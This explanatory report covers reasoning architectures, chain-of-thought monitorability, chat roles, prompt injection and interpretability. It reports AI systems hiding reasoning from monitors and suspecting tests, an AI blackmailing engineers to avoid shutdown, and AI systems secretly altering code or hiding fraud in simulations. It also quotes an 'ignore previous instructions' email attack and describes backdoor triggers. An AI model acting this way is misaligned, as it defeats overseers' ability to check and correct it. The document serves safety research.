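The table is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, which saves a lot of memory. But new entries blur old ones, so the model may fail to retrieve an exact phone number from many pages back. Hybrid models keep some ordinary attention for such cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both open-weight models from the autumn of 2025, have three linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use state-space layers, which maintain a similar summary and learn how quickly to let old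 information fade. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model mostly from linear attention but went back to full attention for M2 because the hybrid did worse on complicated reasoning.

Almost no part of a 2017 Transformer would fit into these models, so by that test much of the layer has kept little more than its name. But none of the changes lets a model carry out a long sequence of steps before it writes a token. Even linear attention adds little sequential computation, because its update is simple enough for a chip to calculate across a whole passage at once.

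### Why a Transformer reasons in text

Each block takes the output of the block below it as input, so the number of blocks limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence before it produces its next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks. A longer question adds more parallel computation but doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps.

Suppose a model with 32 blocks has to follow a chain of 20 instructions, such as "double the number" and "subtract three", and each instruction takes four blocks. (Real models don't divide their work so neatly.) The model can follow eight instructions in one pass. It then has to write down the intermediate result, which enters the network again at the first block, and follow eight more. After writing down a second result, it can follow the last four and give the answer. The text must therefore contain at least two intermediate results. Researchers call this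 text the chain of thought, and *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the working that a person jots down for a hard maths problem.

A later token can also use the activations of earlier tokens through attention. But each block receives only activations that have passed through the blocks below it, so attention cannot return information to the start of the network. Only a written token can, and it carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most about 18 bits, whereas a row of activations in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Passing information through written tokens is therefore inefficient for the model, but it makes the model's reasoning much easier for people to check.

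The argument implies that long sequential reasoning must pass through text, but reasoning that fits into one forward pass can stay unwritten. It also doesn't guarantee that the text is honest or in English. Models write readable English mainly because they learned from human writing. Raschka cautions that a chain of thought need not describe everything that happens inside the model.

Reading the chain of thought is still useful. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers measured it by multiplying the share of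 bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it correctly lets through. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.855. One that always raises an alarm scores zero because it lets no good behaviour through. In their tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

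*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect it. Its many authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### How looping changes the limit

A looped Transformer passes its activations through the same blocks several times before it produces a token. A stack of four blocks run eight times gives the depth of 32 blocks with the weights of four. "Universal Transformers" introduced the idea in 2018, but until 2026 nobody had reported it in a leading commercial model.

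Raschka describes a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion weights. It has two blocks at the start, four shared blocks that repeat, and two blocks at the end. Its developers randomly varied the number of repeats during training, so whoever runs the model can choose it. The last column of this table applies the invented rule of four blocks per instruction.

| Passes through the shared blocks | Blocks applied in sequence | Blocks stored | Instructions followed before writing |
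|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 36 | 8 | 9 |
| 32 | 132 | 8 | 33 |
| 64 | 260 | 8 | 65 |

With eight passes, the chain of 20 instructions still needs two written results. With 32 passes it needs none, so a monitor would see only the answer.

Real models benefit less from looping than the table suggests. On a test of everyday common sense, the research model stopped improving after about eight passes, though it continued to gain on maths and programming. Raschka also cites experiments in which looping hardly affected how many facts a model could store but improved its multi-step reasoning. This makes sense, because models store facts in their weights, and looping adds steps of computation without adding weights.

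Looping also saves less than it seems to. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs 22 blocks twice, so it needs about half the weights of a 44-block stack but roughly the same computation and just as much memory for keys and values. Its developers found that a third pass added little and made training slower and less stable. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, compared looped and ordinary models at equal computation per token. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation to reach the same loss. That saving would be useful, but a laboratory could compete without it.

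A different design would threaten readable reasoning more. In August 2026, researchers tested a model that feeds each token's final activations into the calculation for the next token, alongside the token itself. This gives information a second route back to the start of the network, so unwritten reasoning can continue with no fixed limit. Safety researchers call a model's internal reasoning "neuralese" when people can't reliably understand it. The test model, which had only a billion weights, wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems with no loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions.

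### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used the method for only part of the model. OpenAI has not confirmed this. When Hashim's publication asked for details, the company referred it to a statement in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, neither confirmed nor denied it.

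The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reacted immediately, saying the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* collects his reasons and many other responses. He mainly feared that OpenAI or its competitors would increase looping until models did nearly all their reasoning internally. He had recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and Greenblatt said the work would have suffered greatly without them.

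Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting "a race into unmonitorability". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of blocks, so outsiders can't turn this into a figure. But his statement rules out a model that runs the equivalent of dozens of full passes before each token. It reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who had called the report very bad if true and described Pachocki's statement as great news. Greenblatt's concern about later models doesn't depend on how much looping Astra has.

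OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's detailed safety report describes a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving a model instructions about its chain of thought and counting how often it follows them. This is one of the few tests where a low score is good news, since a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so unasked. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the scores were:

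| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI says Astra is nevertheless better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of this evidence depends on reading chains of thought, which now reveal less, so part of the improvement could come from monitors missing more. Monitors that saw only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. The objection is therefore weaker for misbehaviour visible in a model's actions, such as deleting files, than for questions about motive, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

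### Whether looping explains the decline

Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some looping, but doubts that this made the model much harder to monitor. A looped model still writes a chain of thought, and better models tend to write shorter ones because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, yet nobody argues that using fewer tokens makes Sol far less interpretable. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, also attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence. Gizmodo reports that he ruled out "architecture changes", which it takes to mean looping.

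*Astra is hard to monitor* questions this because the decline was larger than earlier models suggested. AISI measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, with difficulty given as the time a strong student would need. By the essay's estimate, a model of Astra's general ability would reach five to nine minutes. AISI measured about 30 minutes at release, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

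Pachocki's statement helps set an upper limit on how much looping could have contributed. In the invented example, doubling the depth would let a model follow 16 instructions in one pass instead of eight. It is hard to see how that alone could account for several times as many student-minutes, although minutes and steps are different units. Looping is more likely to be a small part of the explanation than the main one. To test this properly, researchers would train two models on the same text to the same loss, one with looping and one without, and compare how much each can do without writing.

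It would be better if looping were the main cause of less readable reasoning, because OpenAI could leave it out of its next model and lose only a modest saving. If the cause is greater intelligence, every laboratory will lose readable reasoning as its models improve, whatever design it uses.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI published its own investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on 10 November 2026. It examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, using two indirect signs of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes had the same effect, so looping can't be ruled out in principle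 as a factor, even if it played a small part in Astra. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Their result on reinforcement learning also reverses one from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models controlled their chains of thought poorly and that more reinforcement learning made them worse at it. Korbak says that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

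draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity. It is easy to see why the two would go together. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working, pretraining rewards a network for producing 408 immediately. The same pressure applies to every conclusion that a writer states without explaining it. The faster fall in OpenAI's perplexity since early 2026 also fits the timing of Astra's decline. The shared limit that OpenAI has proposed would therefore hold back unwritten reasoning to some extent.

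In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) adds a cause more closely tied to how people use the models. Developers try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model might then learn to write whatever looks good. But they have to train its messages to users, other AI systems and tools. Current agents increasingly mix reasoning with messages, so training on one can affect the other.

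Mistakes can have the same effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and the reviewer found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the worry. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic has made a similar mistake with some Claude models, and suggests this may be why Claude models used to control their reasoning better than OpenAI's.

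### The AI Security Institute's results

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might change. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of recent models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. AISI had expected something like this, but some of the properties were weakening faster than it had anticipated.

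凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the main figures. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes. The 40-minute figure is higher than the September one, but both put Astra far ahead of its predecessors.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In tests that pushed models to avoid detection, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but monitors still caught most attempts that required long reasoning or complicated actions.

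The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models, so Astra's design is less likely to be the main cause.

Some of AISI's other findings show what people would lose if they couldn't read a model's reasoning. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96 percent of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Evaluators need to know when a model suspects a test, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. They learned of these suspicions by reading the reasoning, and if the same suspicion formed within a single forward pass, the test would look like an ordinary success.

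### Training models to show their reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. The obvious method, rewarding a model when a monitor approves of its chain of thought, could teach it to write reassuring text while behaving as before. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that needs no monitor. It measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's own output, using a quantity called mutual information:

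I = H(output) − H(output | chain of thought).

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a coding model fixes the program half the time and tampers with the test the other half. Before reading anything, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the chain of thought always reveals which, I is 1. If it leaves the observer 90 percent sure, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and I is 0.53. If the text looks the same in both cases, I is 0.

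Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried this on three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. They had trained one to compress its reasoning, another to obscure it from a monitor, and the third on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. Monitors also became better at predicting when models that had not been degraded were about to give an unsafe response.

This is encouraging, but damage that researchers cause on purpose may be easier to repair than whatever happened to Astra. The formula also doesn't require English, so a private code that revealed the output perfectly would get the same reward as a plain explanation. Developers would still need to check that people can read the result. And rewarding informative writing doesn't stop a model from solving an easy problem without writing anything.

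A company could also run a smaller model for longer. Luna uses more tokens than Sol for similar work, which gives a monitor more to read. But customers would wait longer for answers, and this wouldn't work for tasks that only the largest models can do.

### Who can keep reasoning readable

Readable reasoning has lasted without being locked in. A laboratory can add loops to its next model without anyone's agreement. Customers would hardly notice, because OpenAI has hidden most of the raw chain of thought from them since its first reasoning model. The laboratory would save some computation, but people outside the company would also be affected by the loss of oversight. Lock-in makes a safer alternative harder to adopt at most layers of the stack, but here some lock-in would help keep reasoning readable.

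Developers have some private incentive to keep chains of thought readable. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because a small amount of bad behaviour does more damage in a more capable model. The modest gains from looping also reduce the pressure to use more of it. Neither incentive would offer much protection if someone found a way to train deeply looped models reliably, since the research model kept getting better at maths and programming with extra passes.

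Several people have therefore asked for a shared rule. Korbak wants the leading laboratories to commit never to train a large model whose reasoning people can't monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard with precise technical terms. So far the commitments are vague. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but as Gizmodo notes, it doesn't say where the limit is. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper recommending that developers evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice has developers file these reports with its AI Office.

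A rule about architecture would be the easiest to enforce. An auditor with access to the code could count how many blocks a token passes through and check whether activations feed into later tokens, without interpreting the model's behavior. This would have settled the argument about Astra in a day, but it would not catch a model that needs less text because its pretraining was better. For that, the auditor would have to test how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, as AISI does, and laboratories would have to agree on a limit.

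## The chat format and the assistant role

A chat model has to distinguish between the company's instructions, the user's message, any web pages it opens and its own chain of thought. All of these reach the network as a single stream of tokens, divided only by the markers of the chat format. Laboratories have changed these markers several times, but they have kept the basic roles of system, user and assistant and added others.

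### One stream of tokens

Suppose a travel company tells its assistant to answer in one sentence, and a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" The model receives a marker that opens a message, the word "system", the company's instruction and a marker that closes the message. The same pair of markers then encloses the word "user" and the question. The input ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model then predicts what comes next, as it did in pretraining, and writes "The capital of Peru is Lima." It then produces the closing marker, and the software stops generating text.

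Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that if the last opening marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Each marker is a special token with its own number. If a user types the same characters, careful software splits them into ordinary tokens, so the user can't forge a system message that way. But the model learns only from examples that text after "system" outranks text after "user", and attention mixes information from all the messages in the same way.

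### From sample dialogues to Harmony

The assistant began as a prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah recount in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that in 2021 Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by a real question, and the model continued the pattern by answering the question. Instruction tuning soon made the sample conversations unnecessary. Google trained FLAN (2021) and OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) partly on instructions paired with good answers, and both models could then follow new instructions without examples.

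ChatGPT put this into a conversation in November 2022. When OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to programmers in March 2023, it also published the markup, ChatML. Microsoft explains that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt. In *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, Rickard (2023) thought the principles were more important than the syntax, which was then still in early development.

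OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, use a newer format called Harmony. It adds a developer role to the usual system, user and assistant roles, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, and gives the model separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without Harmony, so older templates don't fit these models even though they share the same three basic roles.

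### What holds the roles in place

Much of the text in modern training sets consists of chat logs and agent records with role labels, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out. In these records the assistant nearly always obeys the system message. Models trained on them produce more records like them, which strengthens the convention even when nobody is trying to teach it.

Software depends on the roles too. Most companies' APIs accept a list of messages, each with a role. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) could therefore use OpenAI's format to describe tools to models from five developers, and *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) sent the same tests to 32 model set-ups through one library. A model that needed a different kind of input would not work with such tests or with its customers' existing programs. Users would also have to learn a new way of working,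 whereas they already know how to hold a conversation.

The markup is much easier to change because the API hides it. Developers who publish their weights have less freedom to change it, since other people run their models, and many stay close to ChatML. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* page describes ChatML as the default for Hugging Face models, and Liquid AI's *Chat Template* shows a similar layout for the company's LFM2 models.

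### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

Developers kept this format for agents by carrying their actions as messages. In a weather example from *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide, the assistant writes a message addressed to a weather function. A program runs the function and returns the result, 20 degrees and sunny, in a message with the role "tool". An agent that works for hours is therefore continuing one very long conversation in which most of the messages come from programs. OpenAI's 2024 rules for model behaviour, reposted in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, specify that the application, never the model, sets a message's role.

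The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises the connection between an application and outside services. Connecting 10 applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 with MCP, because each application and each service needs just one. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools and describes them in words. The application shows these descriptions to the model, passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results as tool messages.

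OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft did so within months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers at the time. The project's existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. No AI company can now withdraw the protocol from its competitors, but nobody can force the operators of thousands of independent servers to install a security fix. Each server's tool descriptions, which are written by outsiders, also go straight into the model's input.

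### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant asked to read a user's latest message. The message contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward every email to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. Databases used to have a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and users' data separately, but a language model has only one input for both.

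Wallace and his OpenAI colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages, then user messages, then tool results. When instructions conflicted, they taught the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To train it on compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across several ranks and rewarded the model for following all the parts. Robustness to attacks rose by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent for kinds of attack left out of training. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

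OpenAI has since added the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ideal behaviour as a shrinking set of acceptable answers. Let B<sub>0</sub> be all possible answers, and let C<sub>i</sub> be the answers that satisfy the role at rank i. Then, working down from the top,

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if any answer satisfies both, and otherwise B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>.

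Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user wants an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The first two requirements allow any Spanish answer that omits the PIN. None of those answers can follow the web page's instruction, so the model ignores it. But if the instruction is to include a link to the page's own site, many of those answers could do so, and under the formula the model would obey. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction in a web page as illegitimate. That is safer, but it rules out tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds.

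Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with a second model that wrote, tested and revised attacks, while short programs checked the answers. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, robustness rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so nearly one attack in eight still worked. The trained model did slightly worse in a comparison of ordinary chat answers.

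McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, measured how well such training holds across the industry. These are some of their results:

| Model | Followed the system over the user | Followed the user over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
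| Average of all 32 set-ups | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Models resisted obviously harmful instructions in tool text better than trivial ones. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94 percent of the time, but kept to the user's language and formatting only about half the time when tool text told them to change it. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised Grok's score on tool text from 31 to 89 percent but had almost no effect on Qwen's. Opus scored perfectly, but the test builds its attacks from fixed templates, while a real attacker can keep trying new wording.

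A model can score low on following the system's task without disobeying it. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), six models fully carried out the system's task in only 9.7 to 55.0 percent of cases where it conflicted with another task. But when an answer matched neither task, the most common fault in nearly every model was doing the chosen task badly.

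### Separating instructions from data

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces prompt injection to the uniform way models handle text from all sources. One remedy, which Wallace and colleagues suggested for future work, is to label every token instead of only the start of each message. The model would add a role vector to each token's usual row of numbers:

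input = row for the token + row for the role.

The word "forward" would then look different to the model in an email and in a user's request, however the attacker phrased the email. The model would still have to learn what to do with the label, so the label would make the ranking clearer without enforcing it. A laboratory could add the label to its next model without requiring customers to change their programs, which already send the roles.

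Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced a stricter design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software checks each action against a set of rules. A malicious email can still supply a false date, but it can't add a step to the program. The design works poorly when the next step depends on what the email contains, such as when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in their inbox.

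Software can also block a model's actions without changing the model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) placed a filter between six leading models and their tools. With neutral instructions, the filter reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often with the filter as without it, so the protection came entirely from the filter.

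### The assistant as a character

Safety training mostly shapes what the model writes in the assistant's role. Anthropic began training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with Claude 3, according to *Claude's Character* (Willison, 2024). Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare the model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of people and fictional beings, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

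This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also start to express a wish to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is only obedient, and the wider change disappears.

Researchers have also found the character in the model's activations. In 2025 Anthropic researchers identified persona vectors, patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Adding one of these vectors to the activations can produce the trait. Anthropic's *assistant axis* is a broader pattern, found in several open-weight models, that tracks how Assistant-like a model's behaviour is. Pushing a model away from this pattern can make it respond as if it were not an AI. Marks and colleagues report that the same pattern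 exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. The character is recognisable across models, but a single emotional conversation can shift a model away from it.

The Assistant character depends heavily on the chat markers. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it came from a programming notebook's data file instead of writing a poem. But some of the Assistant's preferences appear outside its own messages. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a maths problem and a harmful task, it chose the result that led to the maths problem 88 percent of the time and the one that led to the harmful task 1 percent of the time. The pretrained version chose the two results about equally often across many variants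 of the test.

Marks and colleagues don't think these tests settle whether all of a model's goals belong to the Assistant. If they do, developers can concentrate on giving one character good intentions. If the network has goals of its own, good behaviour in the role could hide them. The authors expect that much more post-training could make such goals more likely, which matters because laboratories are putting more computation into reinforcement learning.

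### Good conduct in chat and in agent work

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. In simulations where it worked as an agent, however, Claude sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mostly to the lack of safety training for agents. Adding tools to existing safety exercises substantially reduced misconduct by agents, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises.

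Training on chats can also improve a model's conduct as an agent, if the chats teach the reasons behind good conduct. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of agents resisting temptation reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the agent's values reduced it to about 1 percent, but took some 85 million tokens. Conversations in which Claude advised a user on the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well with 3 million tokens. This is good evidence that training the character can affect behaviour well outside chat.

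Refusals carry over less reliably from chat to tool use. Gupta and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests as plain questions and as tasks with tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe action when the model had tools. The model with the lowest rate, Command R 7B, used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions named specific tools, so some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from the wording.

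Cartagena and Teixeira found larger models refusing in words while carrying out the forbidden action. When the system message encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers judged refusals by the final message and, in most cases, counted any access to sensitive records as forbidden, so a model that opened a file, read it and then declined to share it would count as a failure. This still breaks the rules, but less seriously than handing over the data.

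*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training on written refusals sometimes makes models withhold tool calls as well, but this doesn't work for every model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found more recent leading models from several companies secretly altering code or helping to conceal fraud in simulations. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

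### Whether the convention helps safety

Without roles, a company would have no standard way to rank its own rules above a stranger's email. The roles also make an agent's records easier to audit, because an investigator can see whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page. And a single named character gives safety training a clear target. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved worse in a simulation when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that some of the training's effects depend on the character of Claude.

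That finding also shows the weakness of the approach, since a customer can give the assistant any name. The essay *llms roleplay characters* argues that the major laboratories other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making the Assistant a coherent character. The format also dates from a time when a person read every reply before it had any effect. An agent may now take hundreds of actions between two messages from its user, yet a developer can still test the agent mainly by asking harmful questions and counting refusals.

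Developers can fix that last problem without giving up the roles, which don't cause it. They could give a model each harmful request both as a question and as a task with tools, and publish both results. Cartagena and Teixeira ran more than 17,000 tests for about $120, so this need not be expensive.

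## Whether interpretability and alignment methods carry over to new architectures

A test that gives a model harmful requests works the same way whatever the model's architecture. Other safety methods are less portable, because they adjust the model's weights, read its activations or rely on parts that only a Transformer has. A laboratory's next model might use loops, state-space layers or diffusion, so it helps to know beforehand which methods would still work.

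### What each method depends on

| What the method needs | Examples | What a new design could break |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Evaluations, red teaming | The meaning of the results |
| A model that can learn from scores | Feedback training, written principles | Some of the training formulas |
| Activations | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders | The trained tool, and where to apply it |
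| Particular Transformer parts | Attention-head circuits | The explanation itself |

In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Like other evaluations, it only requires sending inputs and reading outputs. Monitoring a chain of thought also uses only output, but it is the method most vulnerable to a change in architecture, because a new design can move the reasoning out of the text.

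Feedback training makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or another model, have scored highly. Developers can also write principles and have a model judge answers by them. Neither approach requires knowledge of the network's parts.

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that reads one fact from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Steering adds a fixed row of numbers to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, as with the persona vectors that Anthropic found. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a row of activations, x, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

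x̂ = f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>.

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. Training commonly minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣf<sub>i</sub>. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. If this works, one feature might be active only when the text is about Peru.

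A circuit is an account of how particular components work together. The best-known example, the induction circuit, lets a model repeat a phrase. When "Machu" appears again after an earlier "Machu Picchu", one attention head has already marked "Picchu" as the token that followed "Machu", and a later head finds that mark and copies "Picchu". This explanation refers to attention heads, so it can't apply unchanged to a network that has none.

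### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

The research group EleutherAI ran the first broad test of interpretability tools outside the Transformer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the results for Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, which uses a form of linear attention. Both models keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far.

Steering worked in a Mamba model, with slightly smaller effects than in BTLM, a Transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The researchers averaged each model's activations on answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added the difference back while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, and had very little effect on flattery in either. The tuned lens, which learns to predict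 the next token from each layer's activations, also worked on Mamba. Its predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in a Transformer.

The test most relevant to safety was whether a probe could find the truth when a model's answer was false. The researchers trained models to answer wrongly when the prompt contained "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

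| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on paired statements | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Mamba did better than the Transformer on all four averages, but these cover eleven tasks, and scores varied far more between tasks than between architectures. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 for judging sentiment and 0.52 for squaring numbers on Mamba, compared with 0.97 and 0.54 on the Transformer. A developer relying on such a probe would have more reason to worry about a change of task than a change of architecture. A related detector, designed to identify when a model had switched to its Bob behaviour, worked slightly less well on Mamba.

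Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits, which Paulo and colleagues did not do. Their paper, *Towards Universality*, reports induction circuits in Mamba with much the same structure as those in Transformers. One difference is that Mamba often stores information about a token when it processes the next one, so a researcher who looked only at the position where a Transformer would store it could conclude that the circuit was missing.

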